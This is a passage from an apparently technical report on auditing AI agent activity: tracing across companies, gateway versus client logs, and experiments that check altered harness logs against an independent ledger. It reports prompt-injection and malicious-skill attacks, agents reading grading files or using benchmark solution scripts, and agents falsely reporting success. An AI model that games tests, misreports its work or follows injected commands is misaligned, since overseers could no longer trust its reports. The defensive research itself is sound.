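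Solace and Zuplo leave out the arguments largely for this reason. Solace argues that compliance reviewers typically ask for an entry with the user, tool, time and outcome. That may be true when they are reviewing who had access to what, but those fields don't establish what the agent did. Without the arguments, a refund of $62.50 and one of $6,250 would have the same entry. If the shop's policy requires a manager to approve refunds above $100, the same-records lemma applies and the auditor has to return UNDECIDABLE, even though the log might be complete for calls to the refund tool.

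Recording who made a call raises a similar problem. AWS advises customers not to put email addresses in the field that identifies the caller, and suggests a random identifier instead. This protects people if the log leaks. But the shop has to keep a list of which identifier belongs to whom, and if it loses that list, it can no longer tell from the log who took each action.

Several compromises are possible:

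- Record only selected arguments. For refunds, the order number and the amount would settle most questions, and the gateway could drop the customer's message.
- Store the full arguments separately for a short time and keep the rest of the entry for longer. The aiAuthZ service does something similar when it erases old contents but keeps the rows.
- Encrypt the arguments with a key that only the auditor holds. The agent's team then can't browse them, but the firm depends on the auditor not losing the key.
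- Store a fingerprint of the arguments and leave the contents in the payment company's ledger.

Fingerprints of short contents are less secure than they appear. With 10,000 possible order numbers and 100,000 possible amounts, there are a billion combinations. An ordinary computer could calculate every fingerprint within minutes and find the one that matches. Including a secret key in the calculation prevents this, as long as the key isn't stored with the log.

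I expect the right choice to differ by tool, so a gateway that can set it for each tool is better than one with a single switch. Zuplo comes fairly close, because its setting for capturing content is configured per route.

Recording what callers send also creates a risk of false entries. Tool names and user names come from requests, so the sender can influence the text of the log entry. If the gateway writes plain text, a name containing a line break could produce what looks like a second entry, for an action that never happened. Solace recommends a structured format that makes such characters harmless, and its software logs a warning at startup if the customer has chosen a different format.

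### What laws and standards ask for

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events should help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and monitor its operation. Other articles require providers and users to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, so Azure's basic 31-day retention period would be too short for a log that the Act covers. The Act doesn't define completeness in the auditor's sense or require anyone outside the system to write a second record. A shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, so Article 12 probably wouldn't apply to it.

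These duties also start later than the Act first provided. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment took effect on 27 July. The amendment moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety rules already cover.

Two technical standards deal with logging more directly. ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging by AI systems, and prEN 18229-1, a draft European standard, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Both are voluntary, but if the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it can then be presumed to meet the matching requirements of the Act.

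The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, is working on identity and permissions for agents. The main text is *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), which an IETF working group has adopted and replaced with a working-group draft that has "AIMS" in its name. The July version (IETF, 2026) applies existing standards to agents and defines no new protocols. The draft can still change, and no company has to follow it.

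Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose a separate design in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a draft from May 2026. They argue that current audit systems often capture isolated events without consistently representing who delegated a task, what the user wanted or how permissions changed. Recording this information would help to attribute actions and judge whether the agent had permission for them, for which a list of tool calls alone is not enough.

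None of these texts currently requires a firm to keep an independent record. Article 12 doesn't mention one, and the others are voluntary standards or drafts. A customer who wants an independent record has to ask for it in the contract, and should specify who writes it, which actions it covers, whether it includes arguments, and what the gateway must do when it can't write an entry.

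## Tracing one task across several agents and providers

Even if a contract requires the courier to record its agent's steps, the shop's auditor must still match those steps to the shop's requests. Timestamps help, but the courier may receive several lost-parcel claims within the same second. Engineers solve a similar problem with distributed tracing, which gives each task an identifier and passes it along with every request the task causes. If each system writes the identifier into its own records, someone can later join those records into one history.

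### The traceparent header

The identifier usually travels in a web header called `traceparent`. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, gives this example:

```
traceparent: 00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
```

| Field | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Version | `00` | The version of the format |
| Trace ID | `4bf92f35…0e0e4736` | The whole task, as 32 characters that should be random and unique worldwide |
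| Parent ID | `00f067aa0ba902b7` | The caller's own span, as 16 characters |
| Flags | `01` | Whether the caller may have recorded its span (`01`) or didn't (`00`) |

Each participating system keeps the trace ID and replaces the parent ID with its own span's ID before forwarding the request. The header has no signature, so any program that has seen a trace ID can put it on an unrelated request.

A second header, `tracestate`, holds up to 32 entries from tracing vendors. Each vendor gets only one entry and must overwrite it if the request comes back, so the header doesn't list everywhere the request has been.

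### A lost parcel at two companies

Suppose a customer reports a lost parcel and the refund agent hands the claim to the courier's agent, this time through the shop's gateway. The customer's message has no `traceparent`, so the harness creates a trace ID and starts the first span. In this simplified version, each system writes one span, and span IDs have only four characters.

| System | Company | Its span ID | Parent ID it received |
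|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Shop | `a001` | None |
| Gateway | Shop | `b002` | `a001` |
| Courier's agent | Courier | `c003` | `b002` |
| Courier's tool server | Courier | `d004` | `c003` |

An auditor with all four spans can select them by trace ID and order them by parent ID. Commercial products store spans in a similar form. For example, Databricks, a data company that sells a gateway for AI services, uses a trace table with columns for the trace, the span and the parent, and leaves the parent column empty for the first span of a request. In this case, however, the shop stores only two of the four spans, and the courier stores the rest. The W3C standard covers the format of the headers, so the shop would need a separate agreement to see the courier's spans.

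### How the identifier gets lost

Software that relays requests can accidentally drop the `traceparent` header. According to *fix* (syn-zhu, 2026), this happened in kagent, a system for running agents on Kubernetes, where the controller dropped web headers from the requests it relayed. *fix* is a proposed code change that would let the gateway contact agents directly. Under the W3C standard, a receiver that gets a request without the header creates a new trace ID. This splits the record into two shorter traces, and nothing in either one shows that it is incomplete.

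A company may also restart the trace on purpose. W3C's *Trace Context* (2019), an earlier draft, describes a "front gate" to a secure network that does this by replacing every field in the header. This protects against attackers who could flood the tracing system with requests marked for recording, or reuse trace IDs until the records were useless. Restarting also stops an outside service from linking two requests to the same task. W3C calls that privacy risk theoretical and asks vendors to restart traces as rarely as they can.

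Third, the shop may strip the headers from outgoing requests. The IETF's *RESTCONF Trace Context Headers* (2026), a draft about managing network equipment, warns that unauthorised people could use trace headers to infer a map of the network. W3C advises keeping confidential information out of `tracestate` or removing that header from requests to outside systems.

If the courier restarts the trace, an auditor can still follow the task from the shop's trace to the courier's, provided the courier's front gate logs the old and new trace IDs in one entry. If the shop strips the header, it could instead put a claim number in the message and ask the courier to record it. Without some such link, the auditor can't follow the task beyond the shop's own systems. Snowflake, a company that sells data storage and analysis, reports that some of its customers lose track of requests that leave their own systems,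 and that investigating a user's complaint can then take hours or days.

### Trace context in agent protocols

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) puts the trace context inside the message. Each request can have a `_meta` field, where MCP reserves the names `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`. The last of these holds other labels that travel with the task. This lets local tool servers receive the trace context even when they communicate through standard input and output, which has no web headers. A proposal for the Agent Client Protocol, which also uses standard input and output, would reserve the same three names.

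The MCP proposal has "Final" status, but it only sets the names and formats that developers should use when they send trace context. Shared names help because a gateway looking for `traceparent` would miss the same value under a longer name. *The New MCP Headers Are a Gift to Gateways*, an article by the vendor Tigera, says the change gives the audit trail "standard rails". That is fair for names and formats, but a harness that sends no trace context still follows the protocol.

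The trace ID has also become more important since MCP dropped its session identifier in July 2026. According to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a tool server that needs a confirmation now returns a reply marked `input_required` instead of holding the connection open, and the client resends the original call with the answer attached. A refund that needs confirming can therefore appear in the gateway's log as two calls to the refund tool, perhaps handled by different copies of the server. If the harness puts the same trace ID on both calls, an auditor can tell that they probably belong to one refund.

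Agents that call other agents often use the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, which runs over ordinary web requests and can use the standard headers. The June 2025 version of A2A's enterprise guide recommends ("SHOULD") that clients and servers pass on trace context. AG2's manual *Tracing Remote Agents* describes how the agent framework adds `traceparent` to A2A calls so that the calling and called agents' spans share a trace ID and appear in one view.

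Google's *A2A Extensions* describes a different approach, in which the called agent returns a list of its steps. Each step is a call to a tool or to another agent, and if that other agent also supports the extension, its list is nested inside the first. The shop would get the courier's steps without access to the courier's systems. But the courier's agent writes the list itself, so the list can omit steps, as a harness log can.

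### OpenTelemetry's names for agent activity

Joining records from two firms is easier if both use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for traces and other monitoring data, has been defining such names for AI systems. Its *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* has separate parts for model calls, agent operations and MCP, and additions for providers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* says that the name of a span for a model call should consist of the operation and the model. The span's type should normally be `CLIENT`, meaning that the program calling the model wrote the span.

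These conventions aren't finished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026. They still had the status "Development", and on 21 August the repository had no official release. Names can therefore change between versions, and two firms that claim to follow OpenTelemetry may use different names. Other firms use older conventions, such as OpenInference. Kube Agentic Networking, a Kubernetes project, recommends converting those names to OpenTelemetry's. An auditor who skips the conversion could search the courier's records for a tool call, find nothing under the expected name, and wrongly conclude that the entry is missing.

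### A tool for debugging

Google described its tracing system, Dapper, in 2010, and many later tools follow its model of traces and spans. They are mainly meant to help engineers find which of many services slowed a request or made it fail, and a sample of requests is usually enough for that. W3C likewise presents its standard as an aid to analysing problems and performance, and says that the two headers are only for correlating traces.

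A sample can miss the single unauthorised refund an auditor is looking for, but cost pushes firms towards sampling. Snowflake reports that agents' traces are longer than those of ordinary applications, with more and larger spans, and that teams often sample or discard data to save money. Snowflake sells storage for such data, so it has an interest in raising the problem, but W3C also warns that recording every request becomes too expensive under heavy load.

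A trace also records which request led to which, but this can differ from who authorised what. A hostile instruction in a customer's message might cause a refund that the trace correctly links to that message, although the customer had no authority to order it. Surapani and colleagues keep two graphs of an agent's work, one for who passed authority to whom and another for where information came from. Kube Agentic Networking proposes using the `baggage` field to carry the identifier of the user who delegated the task. That would help with attribution inside one firm, but the shop would have to decide whether to let the courier receive the identifier.

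### One complete trace in a thousand

Suppose the shop, the courier and a firm that runs the courier's tools each keep 10 percent of traces. If each chooses at random without regard to the others, all three keep the same trace with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

so a complete chain survives once in 1,000 tasks. If the shop decides first and the other two follow its decision, a complete chain survives once in ten. For 10,000 tasks, the expected numbers are as follows.

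| How the firms choose | Complete trace | Some spans missing | No spans at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each at random | 10 | 2,700 | 7,290 |
| All follow the shop | 1,000 | 0 | 9,000 |

Following the shop's choice is much better for understanding a task from start to finish. Random choice is slightly better for finding out whether something happened, because it leaves at least one span for 2,710 tasks instead of 1,000. Neither is close to adequate for an audit. At the 1 percent rate that Google Cloud suggests for busy systems, three independent choices would leave a complete trace for one task in a million.

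The shop would pass on its decision through the flag in `traceparent`. But W3C describes flags as recommendations, because the caller may be abusive or have a bug, and the receiver may be under a heavier load. The firms could also get matching samples by applying the same rule to the trace ID, for example by keeping every trace whose ID ends in certain characters. Another technique is to wait until a request has finished and keep its trace if the request was slow or failed. This is useful for engineers, but it would discard the trace of an unauthorised refund that went through quickly and without errors.

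The harness usually sets both the flag and the trace ID. An altered harness could set the flag to `00`, and every later system that followed the recommendation would then omit its span. It could also choose a trace ID that the sampling rule would reject. A gateway's audit log should therefore record every request regardless of the flag's value, and use the trace ID only as a label.

### Orphan spans

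Gaps in a trace can be visible even without sequence numbers, because each span records its parent's ID. If the gateway's span `b002` disappears from the lost-parcel trace, the courier's span `c003` still lists `b002` as its parent. Engineers call `c003` an orphan. It is evidence that `b002` existed, or at least that some system sent that ID.

If the tool server's span `d004` disappears instead, no other span refers to it, so the three remaining spans look like a task in which the courier's agent never used a tool. Similarly, if the whole branch of `c003` and `d004` disappeared, the trace would appear to end at the shop's gateway. An orphan can reveal a missing span only if a later span in the chain survives, so it can't reveal the loss of the last action, which is often the one that transfers money.

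In real systems, the caller and the receiver often each write a span for the same call. The courier's agent would then still have a span for its call to the tool server if the tool server's own span disappeared. But the records would look the same if the tool server had never supported tracing. The courier's agent could also record how many calls it made, which would work like a closing count if the agent counted them all.

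A missing gateway record doesn't always create an orphan, either. The W3C standard allows a proxy to pass the header on unchanged. If the shop's gateway did this and wrote no span, the courier's span would list the harness's `a001` as its parent, and the trace would look complete. An operator who wants such failures to be visible should have the gateway create a new span ID for every request, even when it can't store the span.

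Sampling makes orphans much less useful as a sign that an entry was deleted. If three firms each independently keep 10 percent of tasks, the courier keeps a span whose parent the shop discarded in 0.1 × 0.9, or 9 percent, of tasks. The tool firm keeps a span whose parent the courier discarded in another 9 percent. These cases can't overlap, because the courier keeps its span in one and discards it in the other. Sampling alone would therefore create orphans in 1,800 of every 10,000 tasks, and one more caused by a deleted entry would be very hard to notice. A span in the courier's store also looks like an orphan when its parent is in the shop's store, so someone has to combine the two stores before looking for gaps.

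### Server-observed and client-reported spans

Snowflake's Cortex AI Gateway, which is in public preview, combines records from both ends of a connection. When logging is on, the gateway writes a span to a table for each model or tool call that passes through it. Snowflake says agents that already produce traces keep their own spans, with the gateway's spans nested under them. The client sends its spans separately. According to Snowflake's *Add telemetry to your agent harness*, the customer has to turn on collection of client spans at the gateway, where it is off by default, and then set the coding agent Claude Code to send its spans to a special address.

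The client's spans record details the gateway can't observe, such as which shell command took most of the agent's time. But a developer can turn them off by editing a settings file on their own machine, and an altered harness can send false ones. The gateway's spans don't have these weaknesses because the gateway records them itself. Snowflake rightly says that token counts and policy decisions recorded on the server support security reviews better than logs supplied by the client.

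The gateway's spans still include some information that the client supplied. The gateway can confirm which user's token came with a request, but it takes the client program's name and version from the headers the program sent. Snowflake's sample query selects the gateway's spans by the label `aigateway/tracing`. Since gateway and client spans go into the same table, a customer should test whether a client can send a span with that label. If it can, the label alone doesn't prove that a span came from the gateway.

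Databricks' *Monitor all AI activity using the unified trace table* also describes a gateway table that accepts traces from clients. In Redpanda's *Self-Managed Agent Telemetry Reference*, the gateway measures cost, tokens and delays itself, but the transcript of prompts and tool calls comes entirely from spans that the agent exports. The transcript is therefore the agent's own account, even though it appears in the gateway vendor's product.

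When both kinds of span are available, an auditor can compare them call by call.

| Gateway's span | Client's span | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | The call went through the gateway, and the harness reported it |
| Present | Missing | The harness left it out, client reporting was off, or the span got lost |
| Missing | Present | The action was local, the call bypassed the gateway, the gateway failed to record it, or the harness invented it |
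| Missing | Missing | There was no call, or neither side recorded one |

A client's span with no counterpart at the gateway is worth investigating, because the harness may be accurately reporting a call that bypassed the gateway. The shared table can't show which of the two explanations in the last row is correct. A developer with a separate key could still call the model provider directly, even though Snowflake's post has a section headed "No client opts out".

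The provider's bill can reveal such calls. When Snowflake compared its own monitoring data with providers' bills, in what it calls the early days, nearly 50 percent of the spending was "dark spend", which it couldn't tie to any engineer. This figure measures money, not traces, and may include calls that Snowflake had recorded without a usable name. Still, it suggests how much a large technology company's internal records can miss before anyone checks them against an outside source. Snowflake also found a billing error through the comparison and got a refund. For another of its trace tables, Snowflake tells customers to rely on the usage record for amounts and on the trace for what happened.

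## Experiments that compare an agent's log with an independent record

Snowflake's bills showed that its records had gaps, but it had no list of the missing requests. Researchers can get such a list by falsifying a log themselves. In tests with coding agents, Dai and colleagues falsified the harness's log and compared it entry by entry with a second record that they kept outside the harness.

In a survey of sixteen open-source agent frameworks, none kept a log that an outsider could check for tampering against another record, because the harness was the only writer in every framework. Three had an append-only audit log, but a reader would still have to trust the harness that wrote it. Fourteen either kept no lasting record of a session or rewrote or deleted it in normal use. A language model scored the frameworks and had to cite a file and line for each verdict. A second model from another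 company repeated the work and also found no framework that met the standard. Claude Code wasn't among the sixteen because its source code isn't public.

### A ledger at two boundaries

The experiment used five of these harnesses: aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent. Each harness attempted each of fourteen programming tasks twice, with a limit of seven minutes per run. Eight tasks recreated faults from production systems, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems. The researchers made three sets of runs, each with a different model.

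| Set | Model | Harnesses | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Claude Sonnet 5 | All five | 140 |
| Second | DeepSeek V4 Pro | All five | 140 |
| Third | GPT-5.5 | aider, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent | 84 |

They call the outside record a ledger. A proxy logged every request the harness sent to the model and every reply. A recorder logged every program that started and every file that changed in the environment. Another process copied the harness's log as the harness wrote it, so any later edit would show. All these records went into one hash-chained table, and a public service timestamped the latest row.

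For the third set, the researchers ran each harness in a network namespace whose only exit led to the proxy, and no other outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. The harness also had no access to the database account that wrote the environment side. The first two sets had neither protection, so a harness that bypassed the proxy would have gone unnoticed.

Whoever operates the ledger could still rewrite it, but the model provider's own copies are a check on that. For the third set, those copies matched the ledger byte for byte on all 708 model calls. When the researchers later ran cline and opencode with the same model, the provider returned copies of only 426 of their 584 calls, although all 426 matched. The other copies may be missing because these two harnesses use streaming, which the other three don't. An auditor who plans to rely on a provider's copies should test beforehand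 whether the provider can return all of them.

### Matching in both directions

The comparison treats three things as entries: a text the model wrote, the arguments of a tool call, and a tool result as the harness sent it to the model. If an entry is in the ledger but not in the harness's log, the harness left it out. If an entry is in the log but not in the ledger, the harness invented or changed it. Financial auditors also compare records in both directions, to test completeness and occurrence.

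Duplicate entries complicate the comparison. In the following invented example, the shop compares its refund agent's log with a ledger of model traffic. The last two columns show the result under two matching rules.

| Entry | Copies in ledger | Copies in log | Any number of entries may match the same copy | Each copy may be matched only once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund order 1042, 40.00 | 1 | 1 | Match | Match |
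| Refund order 1077, 15.00 | 1 | 0 | Missing from the log | Missing from the log |
| Refund order 1101, 62.50 | 1 | 2 | Match | One extra entry in the log |
| Refund order 1130, 20.00 | 2 | 1 | Match | One entry missing from the log |
| "The bank has confirmed every refund" | 0 | 1 | Extra entry in the log | Extra entry in the log |

Under the looser rule, the shop would overlook the second refund for order 1130, because the one remaining log entry matches both rows of the ledger. Dai and colleagues had this problem in their first set of runs. The omission check missed 14 alterations to text that the ledger held, and in 12 of them the log contained another copy of the same text.

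The stricter rule can raise false alarms because some harnesses store the same message twice for ordinary reasons. In one test, it flagged 2 of 21 unaltered cline logs, while the looser rule flagged none. If both records included an identifier for each call, an auditor could tell whether the agent repeated an action or the harness logged it twice.

Each log format also needs a short program that splits the file into entries, and most need a list of exemptions. For example, a harness may log the result of the last tool call but never send it to the model, because the run ends first. Without an exemption, the reverse check would treat that result as invented. The exemptions depend on the structure of the record and never on particular words, so a harness can't get an entry exempted by including a certain phrase.

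The ledger also creates no entry to match for a tool call that contains only a command of fewer than 20 characters. If the harness left out `rm -rf data`, which deletes a folder, the omission check wouldn't report it.

### How many alterations the checks found

The first test used the 28 aider runs in which the harness omitted a reply or added an invented sentence. The harness's hash chain had passed all 28 logs, as the proof about logs written by one party predicts, but comparing them with the ledger exposed the changes in every one. The researchers then repeated the runs with the harness confined to the proxy and got the same counts.

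In the other tests, a script removed, changed or added one entry in a copy of a finished log.

| Test | Alterations found | Unaltered logs flagged by the reverse check |
|---|---|---|
| aider falsifies its own log | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Edited logs from the first set, compared with the originals | 98 of 115 | Not counted, because the test subtracted findings on the originals |
| Edited logs from the second set, each read alone | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exemptions named beforehand, 1 of 115 with all exemptions |
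| Edited logs from the third set, with rules fixed before the runs | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Edited logs from the later cline and opencode runs, with the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The 98 figure is hard to interpret because the researchers wrote their rules using those same logs. The second set is closer to an auditor's situation, since the rules for splitting logs into entries were written without using its logs. The checks found 43 of 44 omissions, all 28 changed entries and 38 of 43 invented ones. Of the five invented entries they missed, three repeated text already in the ledger and two were in parts of the log that the rules don't cover, such as the user's prompt.

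The false alarms in the second set were a weakness. With only the exemptions named beforehand, the reverse check flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs. Most of these alarms came from final tool results that never went back to the model. The researchers had exempted such results for one harness and extended the exemption to two more after seeing the alarms. This reduced the count to 1, but the lower rate isn't very informative because they adjusted the rules to fit the same logs.

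The third set avoided this problem because the researchers published the rules and exemptions in their code repository before the first run. The reverse check flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs. This puts the false-alarm rate below about 3.5% with 95% confidence, according to the sampling formula financial auditors use. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the 84 runs cover only fourteen tasks and aren't fully independent.

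The lack of false alarms could also have meant that the rules exempted almost everything. To rule this out, the researchers compared 199 unaltered logs from the second and third sets with the ledger of a different task. The reverse check flagged all 199.

In the later runs, the scoring script that the researchers had finalized in advance found only 3 of 8 omissions because it couldn't read opencode's exported database properly. It found all 8 once they decoded the export, and the table uses the corrected figure. The researchers also tested whether a model that knew the rules could get invented entries past the checks. Only one approach worked, and a small repair after the first round stopped it.

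These detection rates apply to alterations that the researchers made themselves. They don't measure how much a typical harness leaves out.

### Omissions in logs that nobody had altered

The same comparison gives some evidence on ordinary omissions. In the third set, the model sent SWE-agent 412 tool calls, and 37 of them (9%) were missing from the saved logs, across 19 of the 28 runs. Of the missing calls, 21 were left out because SWE-agent allows only one tool call per reply, and another 14 included an argument it doesn't accept. The researchers couldn't explain the other two. With the thresholds set in advance, the omission check flagged only 15 of the 19 affected runs.

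The researchers checked 395 unaltered logs and judged 33 misleading because they either lacked something the model had produced or presented the harness's text as the model's. SWE-agent wrote 31 of these. The other two came from aider, which hadn't saved a summary the model wrote. Since the serious gaps were concentrated in one harness, a firm could learn a lot by testing its own harness this way before relying on the log.

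Most of the remaining mismatches were harmless. For example, cline sometimes shortened a long file before saving or sending it, so the two records held different versions of the same text. A firm that compares its records every day would have to explain many such mismatches, or write exemptions for them, before it could spot an important one.

### Why readers missed alterations

Reading a log for signs of tampering would be simpler than comparing it with an independent record. To test this, Dai and colleagues gave altered and unaltered copies of 115 logs to three models and a panel of twenty people. The people saw each copy separately, and the panel's judgment was the majority of three verdicts.

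| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Unaltered copies flagged | Share of omissions flagged | Share of invented entries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 56 of 115 | 6 of 115 | 39% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 98 of 115 | 48 of 115 | 83% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56 of 115 | 23 of 115 | 22% | 80% |
| Human panel | 42 of 115 | 11 of 115 | 35% | 46% |

All four readers found omissions harder to notice than invented entries. A log with an omission often still makes sense, whereas an invented entry can contradict the rest of the log. DeepSeek flagged 22% of the logs with an omission and 20% of the unaltered ones, so its verdict was almost no help in telling whether an entry was missing.

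The researchers had also tried to remove accidental clues. Their first edits left traces such as repeated identifiers and token counts that no longer added up. They repaired the script five times, until Claude, shown both copies side by side, picked the altered one in only 65 of 113 cases, which isn't significantly better than guessing. Someone carelessly editing a log by hand would probably leave more clues.

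Gemini had a high detection rate but also raised many false alarms. It flagged 18 of the 20 unaltered SWE-agent logs. These logs contain many placeholders, which the researchers had substituted for repeated passages to shorten the files, and Gemini seems to have classified some of them as tampering.

Claude's answers also depended on the question. In 14 aider runs, the invented sentence claimed that the agent had run all the tests again and that they passed. When the researchers asked Claude what had happened, it quoted this sentence as the agent's report every time. When they asked whether the log was faithful, it rejected all 14 logs because they contained no output from such a test run. But it also rejected 5 of 13 honest logs, and it rejected only 7 of the 14 logs in which aider had omitted a reply.

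### Why the ledger barely changed the answers

The researchers also asked the models to name the fault in the code and say whether the agent had fixed it. The models answered first from the harness's log, then from the log and the ledger together. Both times, they also had the failing test's output and the final code changes, which the researchers themselves had recorded.

| Reader | Named the fault from the log | Named the fault from the log and ledger | Citations to outside evidence, log | Citations to outside evidence, log and ledger |
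|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 89% | 21.5% | 33.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74% | 72% | 16.0% | 21.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 80% | 16.1% | 21.3% |

The answers hardly changed because the log usually contained enough to diagnose the fault already, and much of the ledger repeated the same conversation. With the ledger, more of the passages the models quoted came from outside the harness. This improved the evidence only partly, because most of what they quoted from the ledger was the agent's own words. An independent copy of "all tests pass" proves that the agent wrote it but doesn't prove that the tests passed.

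When working from the log, the models also overstated how much of their evidence was independently confirmed. They described between 87% and 96% of their citations as confirmed by something other than the agent's own account, but only between 41% and 69% were confirmed under the researchers' rules.

The researchers didn't ask the models to look for alterations using the ledger, so a model might do better with it. But the matching program already finds alterations this way with little compute, and it gives the same answer each time.

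### When the model also receives a false result

A copy of the model's traffic is little help if the harness sends the model false information. To test this, Dai and colleagues changed mini-swe-agent so that it replaced the output of a failed test with a passing one. The false result went to both the model and the log, so the two records agreed. The provider's copy would also have agreed, because it would have contained the same false text.

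The environment-side record revealed the change because it includes exit codes, the numbers that programs return when they finish, normally zero for success. Eleven of the 14 runs had a failed test to disguise, and in all 11 an exit code contradicted the log. This happened in none of the 14 comparison runs.

The agent fixed the code in 12 of the 14 runs despite the false results. In the other two, Claude correctly judged from the log alone that the fault remained. When Claude also had the ledger, it wrongly said in both cases that the agent had fixed it. The false result was more convincing because it also appeared in a second record that seemed independent.

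In the third set, the checks missed one changed entry, in which the script had replaced "FAILED" with "PASSED" in the run's last tool result. That result never went to the model, so the ledger held only the test program's exit code. The exit code would contradict a false "PASSED", but it wouldn't reveal a changed number in an otherwise successful result.

The refund agent could have the same problem. If the harness changed "refund declined" to "refund paid" before the model read it, the log and the model provider's copy would both show a successful refund, but the payment company's ledger would show that no money had moved.

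### What happens inside one tool call

The two matching checks leave out the programs and files on the environment side, because the harness's log usually has no entries to match them. If an agent runs a script that opens fifty files and contacts three websites, the log may contain only one command. *Auditable Agents* measures this difference with two scores. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and fidelity is whether an entry has enough detail to reconstruct the action. The script's entry counts towards coverage but has low fidelity. If the relevant actions include every file a program opens, coverage is low too.

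The operating system can supply the missing detail, but someone then has to match it to the agent's actions. *Right to History* (2026) suggests checking the actions an agent declares against kernel records.

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, describe a system that tries to make this connection. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel. Some of these programs copy the agent's messages to and from the model at the encryption library, much as Gopalakrishna's system does. Others record when a program starts, opens a file or connects to an address. AgentSight then links the two streams in three ways:

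- It traces each program back through the programs that started it until it reaches the agent.
- It looks for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply from the model.
- It looks for file names, web addresses and commands from the reply in the arguments of later system calls.

Zheng and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they say that these signals definitively establish what caused an action. Two things can happen close together by coincidence, and a job that runs a day later falls outside the time window. The record of which program started which is better evidence, although it could miss a program that a background service starts on the agent's behalf.

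A second language model reads the linked record and looks for problems. In one case study, an agent had to build a program whose instructions led it to a web page with a hidden command. The agent followed the command and sent a system file listing the machine's user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model identified the attack. In another case, the second model found that an agent was repeating the same failed web search. In a third, six agents working on the same code were delaying each other by locking files.

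AgentSight slowed three programming tasks by 0.4%, 3.4% and 4.9%, or 2.9% on average. The researchers ran each task only three times with AgentSight and three times without, so these figures are rough. The case studies don't measure how complete AgentSight's logs were, because the researchers had no separate count of what the agents did.

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) runs the agent in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating system. Linux Audit records system calls by the agent and every program it starts, and the network monitor Zeek logs the traffic. AgentSpy summarises each run as a list of commands, files and hosts, with a count for each. It leaves out frequent system calls on files that are already open.

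In one task, an agent had to find fake references in a bibliography. It ran a short program that looked up seven titles, which its log recorded as a single entry. AgentSpy's record showed that the program had connected 35 times to Crossref, a database of publications.

Bühler and colleagues ran three models on 77 tasks, three times each. All three runs passed the tests for 88 combinations of task and model. Two reviewers read AgentSpy's reports on these 88 and found activity unrelated to the task in 16. The agent had contacted an irrelevant service in eight cases and read the files used to grade its work in six. In 15 of the 88, at least one run reached the answer without following the guidance supplied for the task, and in two of those the agent had used the benchmark's own solution script.

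The tests had missed all of this, but the agents' own logs may have recorded it. When an agent opens a grading file with an ordinary command, that command appears in its log. The reviewers also consulted the logs when an agent's purpose was unclear. The paper doesn't report how many of these cases could have been found from the logs without AgentSpy.

In a separate test, the researchers hid attacks in skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts. An instruction in the skill told the agent to run a malicious script. They tried five kinds of attack five times each, and the agent ran the malicious script in 18 of the 25 runs. Falco, a monitoring tool that applies rules to system calls, raised an alert in 14 of those 18 runs. It raised none in the 7 runs where the agent did not run the script, or in 25 comparison runs without the malicious instruction.

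In all four missed attacks, the script added an attacker's address to the settings of Git, the tool that stores versions of the code, so that someone might later send code there. The change stayed inside the agent's permitted folder and used no network connection, so no rule matched it. A rule that flags new addresses in those settings could catch it, but would also flag some ordinary tasks that need to add one.

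The researchers found no significant slowdown from AgentSpy, but their test could have detected only a large one. They ran each of twelve tasks ten times with monitoring and ten times without. In eight tasks the median time was shorter with monitoring, which must be chance, since monitoring can't speed up an agent. In one of the other tasks the median was 141 seconds with monitoring and 107 without, but that difference wasn't significant. The researchers calculated that detecting the differences they observed would take between 30 and 18,200 runs of each kind.

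Bühler and colleagues describe their record as complete at the operating system's boundary, meaning that it includes every program started, file accessed and host contacted. But Linux Audit can drop records under heavy load, and they don't report a count of lost events, so the claim needs a load test like the one Sekar and colleagues ran.

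## Field studies of what agents report and what they executed

Field studies use sessions from ordinary programming work, so they can show how often an agent's account differs from what happened, even when nobody has altered a log. The call the model sent, the action the system executed, and the report the agent gave afterwards can all differ from one another.

*Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a small test in which 13 models each tried three times to save code changes in Git with a message that contained quotation marks. Every model wrote a correct command, but the software that passed the command to PowerShell, a Windows program that runs text commands, interpreted the quotation marks a second time and removed them. Only 1 of the 39 runs saved the intended message, and in 19 runs the agent wrongly reported success. A log of the calls as sent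 would show a correct command in every run.

### What the final report leaves out

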